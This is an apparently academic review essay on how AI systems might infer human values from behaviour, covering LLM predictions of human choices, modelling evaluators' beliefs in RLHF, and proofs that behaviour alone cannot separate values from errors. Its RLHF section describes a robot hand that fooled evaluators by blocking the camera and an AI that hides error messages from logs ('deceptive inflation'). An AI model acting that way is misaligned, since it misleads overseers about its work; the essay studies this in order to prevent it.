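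Overconfidence alone does not explain why assistants do worse than base models. Assistants also picked out people's likeliest responses less often, which means that post-training had changed which response they rated most likely. Overconfidence can worsen NLL without changing that ranking. Suppose 60% of people would take $5 for certain over a gamble. An assistant that gave the certain $5 a probability of 95% would get a poor NLL, but it would still rank the more popular option first.

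The gap was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average gaps of 0.18 for language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training a model to reason correctly then overwrites them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

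They also told the models about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. This made practically no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. A person's own record may be more useful. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained partly to predict answers withheld from people's personal records. According to its developers, its average accuracy across 29 kinds of behaviour was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models.

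### Models that expect people to be rational

Given a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $11, many people would choose the $5, even though the gamble is worth $5.50 on average. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices in up to 9,831 problems of this kind and compared the predictions with what people had chosen.

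When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions partly matched people's choices, with a correlation of 0.61, but greatly overestimated how closely people follow the rule. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes appeared to make no use of the probabilities.

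The researchers then reversed the problem. They showed the models which of several sets of objects a person had chosen and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human observers at 0.97. But people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the model was matching an assumption that the gambling data show to be wrong.

Baker and colleagues warned that a model could match human observers closely and share their mistakes, and GPT-4o seems to do this. An evaluator checking its interpretations might miss these mistakes because the interpretations would seem like common sense.

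Models newer than GPT-4o still tend to make rational choices themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless their instructions suggest otherwise. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average than a guaranteed amount, and 2.6% of the time when it was worth less. When the two were worth the same, it took the gamble only 27.8% of the time, which looks more like human caution. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in a working paper on economic decisions. Answers in tasks about preferences became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced, but the most advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

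However, these newer studies mostly concern what a model chooses for itself. A rational model might still be good at predicting irrational people, just as a chess grandmaster may predict a beginner's blunders without making them. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved much the same whether it was predicting people's choices or pretending to be a person, but that may not be true of its successors.

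### Models that predict a spread of answers

Decision models are a recent type of AI that takes a description of a situation and a fixed list of options, then gives each option a probability without writing any text. Developers train them for jobs such as deciding which customer requests to handle first. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tests whether these models can stand in for people in economic research. It compares ten decision models with eight language models in a household spending survey, a set of economic games and a field experiment with job applicants.

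The study tested separately whether a model gave typical answers and whether it reproduced the full range of human answers. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose 50% of people split some money equally with a stranger, 30% keep it all and 20% give away a little. A model that always splits the money equally gives a more typical answer than a randomly chosen person 50% of the time. One randomly chosen person gives a more typical answer than another only 31% of the time. By this measure the model seems more human than a real person, even though it never makes the choices that half of people make.

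Several language models got such "superhuman" scores in the economic games. They beat the four leading decision models at giving typical answers, but the decision models came closer to the full range of human answers in 79 of 80 comparisons. In the spending survey, which asked what people would do if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%, all but two of the language models matched the range of answers worse than a model that treated every answer as equally likely. The leading decision models beat all the language models on that measure and were about as good as the language models at giving typical answers.

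The job experiment is the closest of the three to real life. Applicants for call-centre jobs chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one, and the researchers varied the wages. The share who chose the flexible job fell gradually as its relative pay fell. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual change, but the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

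Predicting a gradual change in a population's choices is useful to an economist, but it doesn't show what any individual wants. Suppose 60% of applicants would accept $1 an hour less to work from home. Perhaps 60% of them firmly want to and the rest firmly don't, or perhaps everyone is undecided and has a 60% chance of saying yes. A decision model that predicts 60% is equally accurate in both cases, but an AI advising one applicant would need to know which was true.

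The original experiment also found that 25–30% of applicants seemed to be choosing at random, an estimate based on how many took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Saxena and colleagues removed this estimated inattention before comparing the curves, and found little or none in nearly all the AI models. Removing it is sensible, but it assumes that hardly anyone would give up $5 an hour to keep fixed office hours. The choices themselves don't show whether an applicant wasn't paying attention or had an unusual taste for routine.

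Saxena and colleagues caution that the models may have been trained on some of this human data. They also note that more capable models are often "hyper-rational" in economic tests, so they recommend training decision models on real human choices instead of expecting general advances in capability to make them behave more like people.

### The smoker's next cigarette

A model could predict every cigarette a smoker lights, to the minute, and so achieve a perfect negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0. It could also predict that she will tell her doctor on Monday that she wants to quit, and tell a friend outside a bar on Friday that she enjoys smoking too much to stop. Both statements count toward the score only as responses to predict, so the score gives an AI no basis for acting on one rather than the other.

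In many of the Psych-101 experiments, researchers gave participants a goal. If a participant is told to win points and keeps choosing the worse machine after plenty of practice, a researcher can call that a mistake. A smoker has no assigned goal, so a researcher would have to work out what the smoker wants before calling smoking a mistake. Centaur's results with altered prompts suggest that a model can predict people well without working out what they want.

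A good predictor can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way in an experiment where people compared two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule did, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They then wrote a new rule that gave weight to both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability. It fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could understand it.

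The same approach might reveal that the smoker lights up after arguments, or whenever she can see the packet. An AI could also use the predictor for situations that haven't happened, such as being offered a pill that would permanently remove her craving. A correct prediction that she would take it would be good evidence that she wants to quit. But the prediction would have to be reliable in a situation unlike any in her records, and someone would still have to decide that her choice about the pill is better evidence of her values than her smoking another cigarette.

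## Modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour

An AI often has to interpret the choices of an evaluator judging its work. She may know exactly what she wants and still reward the wrong behaviour because she is mistaken about what the AI did.

This happened in an early experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. But a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball. On video it seemed to be holding the ball, so the evaluators approved.

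OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A fix like this is possible when the designers know what the evaluators are getting wrong and can show them the work more clearly. That is much harder when the evaluators are judging ten thousand lines of code. Another option is to accept that evaluators make mistakes, and to interpret their approval in light of what they believed. If the AI knows that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

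### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens without this correction in RLHF, which normally assumes that evaluators see everything the AI does. In one example, an AI installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The AI can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6 to the user, and skipping the job is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −8 if it doesn't, because the user then finds out at a worse moment. When the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the AI hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. She therefore values such a log at 0.25 × −8, or −2.

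| What the AI does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | −1 | 2 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −2 |

RLHF trains the AI to do whatever looks best to the evaluator. With these numbers, it learns to hide errors whenever she puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the AI looks better to the evaluator by making her overestimate its work more than she otherwise would.

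A more suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the AI can print a long report that the user would prefer not to see. Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 5 and a success with a report is worth 4. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an empty log means the AI did nothing, she values it at 2.5, so the AI learns to print the report every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with her advisor going through last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

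They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training leads to a policy that looks best but isn't, and the policy that really is best doesn't look it. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.) The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that training favours has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy.

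An evaluator who knew the AI's habits would be harder to fool. Once the AI hides every error, an empty log always means a hidden failure. An evaluator who realised this would value an empty log at −8, and the AI would no longer gain by hiding errors. An ideal reasoner who knew the AI's policy exactly would judge it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

The researchers also tried giving the AI a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. The evaluator still follows the Boltzmann formula, but using the values she expects given what she has seen. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled her beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that test didn't determine which policy was best.

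The fourth test failed for the same reason. When the installation works, the log looks the same whether or not the AI switched off error messages, so the evaluator's feedback reveals only an average of how much she values the two outcomes. An AI with a perfect model of her beliefs could still conclude that she highly values installations with error messages switched off.

### From sequences of events to features

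In that model, the evaluator assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced what she sees, but nobody does this for a log with thousands of lines. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, which are higher-level properties such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the code contains a security hole". Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge.

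Their model has four parts. It lists the features that matter to the evaluator. It also contains her ontology, which in their usage includes how strongly each feature is really present in everything the AI might do. Her feature beliefs describe how strongly she thinks each one is present in what she sees. Finally, the model can rule out some values in advance, if the designer knows enough about the evaluator to do so. Two equations connect these parts:

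true value of what happened = Σ (true strength of feature × value of feature)

evaluator's rating = Σ (strength she believes in × value of feature)

Each feature has the same value in both equations. An AI that knows the evaluator's beliefs can use her ratings and the second equation to find those values, then put them into the first to score what really happened.

The choice of features greatly affects how useful this is. As Lang and Forré point out, a model with a single feature called "goodness" could fit any evaluator, but to use it the AI would already have to know how good everything was. The AI needs to be able to detect the features without knowing what the evaluator values.

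In the robot hand example, suppose there are two features, "near the ball", with a value of 0, and "grasped", with a value of 1. From a bad camera angle, the evaluator believes both features are present whether or not the hand has grasped the ball.

| What the evaluator sees | True features | Features she believes in | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad angle, hand holding the ball | Near, grasped | Near, grasped | 1 |
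| Bad angle, hand in front of the ball | Near | Near, grasped | 1 |
| Clear view, hand beside the ball | Near | Near | 0 |

Suppose the AI has only the first two ratings. If it assumes that the evaluator saw what really happened, it will conclude from the second rating that being near the ball is worth 1, and from the first that grasping adds nothing, when in fact grasping is worth 1 and being near the ball adds nothing.

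If the AI has a correct model of her beliefs, it avoids that mistake but still can't work out how much she values each feature. It can infer from both ratings only that the two features together are worth 1. Grasping could be worth 1 and nearness 0, or the reverse, or nearness could be worth 3 and grasping −2. A real grasp is worth 1 in total in every case, so the AI knows how much the evaluator values success. But it doesn't know the value of hovering near the ball, which could be 0, 1 or 3. If it settled on 1, it would have no reason to close its fingers, and if it settled on 3, it would avoid closing them.

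In the third rating, the evaluator can see that the hand is near the ball without holding it, and she gives it 0, so nearness is worth 0 and grasping must be worth 1. The AI can then score what really happened in the second row at 0. An AI that ignored what the evaluator could see would find that the same behaviour had earned 1 from one angle and 0 from another. If it averaged the two ratings, it would value hovering at 0.5.

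### Ambiguity and completeness

Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as everything the ratings cannot determine about the true values of the AI's behaviour, even when the AI has the right belief model and knows every rating. To find it, they look for changes to the feature values that leave every rating the same. In the example, before the clear view, the AI can add any number to the value of nearness and subtract the same number from the value of grasping. They then work out how much those changes affect the true value of anything the AI might do.

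A belief model is complete when the ambiguity is zero. The AI doesn't always need to know the value of each feature for this to be true. If a magnet pulled the ball into the hand whenever the hand came near, the AI could never do one without the other, so it wouldn't matter which one the rating was for.

Lang and Forré also show that a model is complete if the true features of anything the AI might do can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed in at one time or another. If we write nearness first and grasping second, the bad angle always gives her the belief (1, 1). No multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, 0), the true features of a hovering hand, so the condition fails. With the clear view, (1, 0) is one of her beliefs, and the condition holds.

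The condition can hold even when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose that in the third row the hand was holding the ball, but she thought it had missed and gave it 0. An AI that knew what she believed would learn just as much from this rating as from an accurate one. It needs variety in her beliefs and an accurate record of them.

Prior knowledge can also make up for missing ratings. Lang and Forré imagine an AI learning what a child likes from her ratings of four stories with different mixtures of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to work out the value she places on each feature. If the AI knows in advance that her value for scariness is exactly the opposite of her value for moral lessons, it needs only three.

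But modelling cannot recover a value that never affects a rating. In another example, an evaluator rates blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If she never notices a hole in any block, her ratings would be the same whether she hated security holes or loved them, and an AI could conclude that she wants more. Suppose instead that she spots a hole in a second block. She gives 2 to the first block, which she thinks is valid code, and −8 to the second, which she thinks is valid code with a hole. The AI can work out that a hole is worth −10 to her and correct the first block's score from 2 to −8.

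The evaluator therefore has to recognise each important kind of flaw at least some of the time, unless the AI has relevant prior knowledge. This requirement is much weaker than catching every instance, but it is still a serious one for highly capable AI systems, whose work might contain flaws that no human evaluator has ever recognised.

Any real belief model will also be slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues proved for their earlier model that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. This is more reassuring than the results on wrong discount rates, but the error can still be multiplied by a large factor.

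In the robot hand example, suppose the AI assumes that in the clear view the evaluator believed the ball was grasped to a strength of 0.05, when the correct figure is 0. It will infer that grasping is worth 1.05, which is nearly right. Now suppose the second view is almost as bad as the first, so that she believes the ball is grasped to a strength of 0.9 and rates it 0.9. If the AI assumes 0.95, it will infer that grasping is worth 2 and nearness −1. The error in the belief model is the same size, but it has a much larger effect because the AI has to infer the values from a tiny difference between the two views.

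### Covering a belief model nobody can write down

Nobody has a list of the features that matter to a human evaluator, or a record of her beliefs about them. According to Lang and Forré, a substitute for the true model of the evaluator must therefore "cover" it. This means that for any values the evaluator might have, some set of values in the substitute must produce the same ratings and the same true value for everything the AI might do.

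If a covering model is also complete, the AI can use it in place of the true model. Any set of values that fits the ratings in the covering model will give the right score to everything the AI does. The AI may need more evidence with the covering model, though, because its ambiguity is always at least as large as the true model's.

They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. There are sixteen ways to arrange the two, but the evaluator doesn't care about orientation, so to her there are only three: the hand is on the button, next to it, or diagonally opposite. She watches from below and can't tell the top row from the bottom. The designer knows that only pressing the button can earn a reward, but doesn't know where pressing it earns one.

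An AI that treats all sixteen arrangements as different can cover her model by giving the same value to arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. Lang and Forré show that this covering model has no ambiguity. But if the AI lets mirror images have different values, it can raise the value of pressing in one arrangement and lower it by the same amount in the arrangement flipped top to bottom. These two arrangements look identical from below, so the ratings stay the same. The larger model still covers the evaluator's but is no longer complete.

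One way to show that one model covers another is to find a translation between them. It is enough that each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the substitute's features, and that the same weights translate the substitute's version of her beliefs into her real ones. Because the translation has to exist but the AI doesn't have to know it, this approach might help with the pointers problem of matching a person's concepts to an AI's.

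### Using foundation models as covering models

Lang and Forré suggest looking for such a substitute inside a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad range of data. When the model processes an input, it produces many internal numbers called activations. Research on language models has found that a weighted sum of these numbers often indicates how strongly a human concept is present. A tool known as a sparse autoencoder finds many such sums at once. The activations could therefore serve as features, even though no one has named them.

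In the proposal, the foundation model first reads what the evaluator saw, and a simple program learns which weighted sum of the model's activations best predicts her ratings. The foundation model then reads a full record of what happened, and the program applies the same weights to the new activations. The result estimates how the evaluator would have rated the AI's behaviour if she had understood it.

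For this to work, the foundation model's activations must represent the full record more accurately than the evaluator understands it. If the model is scoring a mathematical proof, for example, its activations must reflect whether the proof is correct. But when the model processes only what the evaluator saw, its activations must reflect the same misunderstanding she had. Suppose it processes the video of the robot hand from the bad angle and detects from a shadow that the hand isn't touching the ball. Its activations will then represent nearness without grasping. The evaluator's rating is still 1, so the program will learn to reward nearness, which is the original mistake.

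Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and offer three ways to handle it. The simplest is to start with tasks where the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, so that a more capable reader would learn nothing extra from what she saw. The same foundation model can then handle both steps. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that while the system learns from the ratings, it reads only what the evaluator saw, not the full record.

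For other tasks, designers could tell the foundation model, or train it further, to think like a typical human evaluator. It might then give the answers an evaluator would give while its activations still represented the truth. Researchers have found that activations can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Centaur provides some evidence to the contrary, since its activations help to predict people's brain activity during the same tasks.

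The third idea is to use an earlier version of the foundation model, saved before its training was finished. It would be less capable than the finished model, but not necessarily in the same ways as a person. It might know facts the evaluator has never heard of, yet miss something she would spot at once.

### Assumptions and evidence

Lang and Forré present a theory with worked examples and no experiments. They assume that a feature adds the same amount of value whatever else is present. But an evaluator might value a grasp when the hand is holding a ball and not when it is crushing an egg. A designer could add "crushing an egg" as a separate feature, but would have to think of it first, or hope that the foundation model's activations already include it. The theory also assumes that whatever scores the AI's behaviour can read everything that happened, which may be impossible in a complex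 environment.

In the main theory, the AI also knows the evaluator's exact rating of everything she might see. Real ratings are noisy and limited in number, and RLHF usually collects comparisons instead. Using comparisons can matter even in the robot hand example. Suppose the evaluator compares the bad angle with the clear view. The AI can learn that grasping is worth 1 from how reliably she prefers the bad angle, but it can't learn the value of nearness, because the hand is near the ball in both views. It might think that hovering is worth 5 more than staying away. It would need another comparison that included a hand nowhere near the ball. Lang and Forré note that with foundation models, their guarantee fails when the feedback consists of comparisons, and that only experiments can show how much this matters.

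They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers know, so that the theory makes definite predictions. Recent work has explored related ideas without testing this proposal. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also argues that a reward model can go wrong if it uses only what is currently visible, and instead gives the reward model beliefs based on the whole history. But those beliefs come from a learned model of the environment, so they reflect the evidence rather than an evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

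*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) takes an approach closer to the white lines in the robot experiment. A person teaches an AI to sort cards, and when the person's behaviour suggests they are wrong about what the AI already knows, the AI tells them. Correcting a false belief is often simpler than modelling its effects, if the AI can detect the mistake, the person can understand the correction, and training hasn't given the AI a reason to withhold it.

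The most relevant evidence from real people is about what they believe an AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator comparing two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff edge and the other on a longer, safer road. Suppose the time saved on the short road is worth 10 points and a crash loses 1,000 points. An evaluator who thinks the chance of a crash on the cliff road is 0.1% expects to lose 1 point to crashes and prefers that road, while one who thinks it is 5% expects to lose 50 and prefers the longer road.

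Dandekar and colleagues found in a study with human participants that changing people's beliefs about an AI's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Their simulations also suggest that evaluators often give worse feedback if they assume the AI will behave perfectly from then on. A belief model may therefore need to include what evaluators expect the AI to do next. The two people watching the car have the same values and agree about everything in the clips, but an AI that modelled only their beliefs about what had already happened would conclude that one of them cared less about safety.

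## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every method described so far gives the AI something besides behaviour. Reddy and colleagues told it what the players were trying to do, Shah and colleagues either revealed some of the rewards or assumed that people are close to rational, and Lang and Forré supplied the evaluator's beliefs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that far more data and computing power would not be enough for an AI to manage without such help.

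### What unlimited data would leave open

Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how she would answer any question. The AI must find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because a real AI would have much less information, and he considers even this version far from solved.

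The table makes prediction trivial, but an AI meant to do better than the person needs more than prediction. Suppose a mayor has planned her city's roads for twenty years. An AI that imitated her perfectly would approve the same roads, including the bypass that made traffic worse. To improve on her record, the AI needs a model of her errors so that it can tell which decisions to copy and which to correct. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

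As with the smart pantry, better predictions wouldn't supply that model. Christiano doubts that anyone could write one by hand either, because he thinks describing how people depart from their goals is probably as hard as describing everything they do. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, where people act fairly rationally and a simple allowance for error is roughly right.

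Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had the same idea independently, as he acknowledged in the comments on his essay *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He and Sören Mindermann then turned it into a formal argument.

### One smoker, three sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a planner and a reward function that together produce a policy:

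p(R) = π

Here p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. The AI knows the whole policy and how the world works, so it can already predict everything the person will do, and watching her longer would teach it nothing. It has to infer p and R from π.

If we model a daily smoker's life as one repeated choice, whether to smoke, at least three combinations of planner and reward function lead her to smoke.

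| Planner | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks whatever is worth more | 1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Biased: adds 2 to the value of anything that relieves a craving | −1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Anti-rational: picks whatever is worth less | −1 | 0 | Smokes |

An AI that believed the first account would keep her supplied with cigarettes, while one that believed the second would help her quit. The third account also implies that she would be better off not smoking, but it applies to everything else she does. If she always picks the worse option, then she eats breakfast even though she would rather not, and she looks both ways before crossing the road even though she would rather be run over.

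Observing more of her behaviour doesn't help the AI choose between the accounts. Suppose she buys nicotine patches and tells her doctor that she wants to quit. We can extend the rational account by adding that she enjoys doing both, and the anti-rational account by adding that she hates doing both. These additions sound absurd, but they fit everything she does. With the man who left his seatbelt off, the AI could look for a situation in which an odd belief would lead him to act differently than an odd desire would. No such situation exists for the smoker, because all three accounts always predict the same behaviour.

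Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a model of how a person turns a reward function into behaviour) connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the policy. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in IRL. If every reward is doubled, the person's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't matter that behaviour can't reveal the difference. And if two reward functions differ only in situations that the person hasn't yet faced, the AI can put her in those situations and watch. The ambiguity between values and errors does matter, and new situations don't remove it. In terms of probability, the AI needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward function:

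P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is how plausible each planner was to begin with. The AI can't calculate the left-hand side until someone supplies P(p), which it can't learn from the smoker's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an AI could do as a result. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn under the person's true reward function and what the AI's policy earns. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the AI must either buy the smoker's cigarettes or throw them away, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it chooses wrongly, its regret is 2, which is the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever she prefers, and no other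 strategy has a better worst case. The theorem concerns only the worst case, though, and an AI with sensible assumptions about smokers could do much better on average.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case without some further premise. The smoker's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The parallel is close but not exact, because what she wants could be an ordinary fact about her, like her blood type, that her behaviour does not reveal. But calling her craving a mistake and her wish to quit a value is a judgement as well as a description, and someone could disagree with it while accepting every fact about what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the premises needed to infer her reward function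 from her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists face a similar problem, since countless theories fit any set of observations. They usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. But this principle doesn't necessarily rule out the idea that a woman loves buying patches and throwing them away, even though that idea seems needlessly elaborate.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short program can print a million 7s in a row, so their complexity is low. A million digits from a ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity, because a program can do little better than list them.

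They then construct three pairs that they call degenerate, in which either the planner or the reward function does almost all the work.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Does what she does, whatever the rewards | Everything is worth 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else |

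None of these pairs would help the smoker. An AI that served the indifferent pair's reward function would have no reason to do anything for her. With the greedy pair, it would do exactly what she would have done, which is the mimicry Christiano described. With the anti-greedy pair, it would do anything except what she would have done.

Yet all three are about as simple as a pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for her policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each simple programming step adds 100 bits. Any program for a pair that produces her policy becomes a program for the policy itself with one more step, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can have a program shorter than 999,900 bits. A programmer can build the greedy pair by starting from the policy and adding two steps, one that rewards whatever the policy would do and one for the greedy planner. The result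 is 1,000,200 bits long, within 300 bits of the minimum.

Suppose the AI avoided all three and found the pair that most people would consider reasonable, in which the smoker wants to quit but a craving gets in the way. It would still have to choose between that pair and one that reverses both the rewards and the planner. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and describing the reversed pair takes only two extra minus signs.

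A few bits can matter more than this suggests. An AI that strictly followed a simplicity rule might halve a pair's probability for every extra bit, so a 20-bit difference would mean odds of about a million to one. But which pair the AI favoured could then depend on whether the programming language had a shorter command for "highest" or for "lowest", which has nothing to do with whether someone wants to live.

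Not every step of the argument has the same standing.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Some planner connects any reward function to any policy | Proved |
| Whatever the AI does, it risks at least half of the worst regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues for an equivalent problem |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A pair and its mirror image are about equally simple | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
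| The reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest ones | Conjecture |

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a reasonable pair has to contain a huge amount of detail about biases. In one experiment on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to specify how strongly this affects her, and why the effect seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. Second, they argue that the reasonable pair contains information that isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a famous gambling puzzle sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Third, people have studied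 human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for extracting values from behaviour.

The argument from detail is the weakest. A reasonable pair may well be complex, but so is the policy, because a human brain produces it. The argument works only if the pair is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If the brain contains something like values and a planner, that program might work by simulating them, and the reasonable pair would then be among the simplest. The argument from disagreement is better. If two well-informed people can accept the same policy and still disagree about which parts are mistakes, one of them must be adding something that isn't in the policy. It is therefore plausible but unproven that simplicity favours the wrong answer. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity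 can't be relied on to find the right answer.

### Where the argument could fail

The proofs apply only to "reasonable" programming languages. Without this restriction, someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct account of the smoker and every other account takes a million pages. Occam's razor would select the correct account in that language, but only because the inventor already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, in short programs. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement is mild.

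A measure of simplicity that counted running time would penalise the greedy planner, which is short but slow because it has to consult the policy once for every action the smoker could take, or 100 times if she has 100 options. It wouldn't penalise the indifferent planner, which consults the policy only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy planner can avoid the penalty too if it can read the program for the reward function and find the policy inside it. Others have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a model of a person who is indifferent on odd-numbered days and greedy on even ones.

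The theorem assumes that the AI sees only behaviour, so examining how the person reasons is a more serious way round it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he probably will. If her mind ran on a program that someone could read, they could tell which was true. The program would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50%.

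This helps only if the reader knows which quantity in the program stands for her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels. In *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, Armstrong argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism behind a person's behaviour, but not for labelling the mechanism's parts. An AI with a complete wiring diagram could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". It could also treat both as mere wires carrying signals to an enormous planner, which is the indifferent pair again. He suggests ruling out such mistakes with further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. One reader objected that there might be no part that corresponds to preferences, and that they could instead be something onlookers calculate from the whole.

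Even a complete description of a very simple mechanism can leave open what it values. In the earlier essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Pressing the switch could be interpreted as brain surgery that overrides what the machine wants, a release from a tedious obligation, or a change in what it enjoys. Some readers replied that such a machine no more has values than a pen does. That may be true, but people can change in much the same way. If a smoker starts taking a medicine and loses all interest in cigarettes, a complete description of her brain before and after might not settle whether the medicine freed her from a craving or took away a pleasure.

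Asking her would not settle the question, because what she says is also behaviour and is already in the table. The AI needs a reason to believe what she told her doctor on Monday over what she told her friend on Friday. Everything that other people have written about smoking is behaviour too. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that psychology papers can't help an AI that has no idea what a preference is, because it can treat a paper on addiction only as evidence of what psychologists tend to write.

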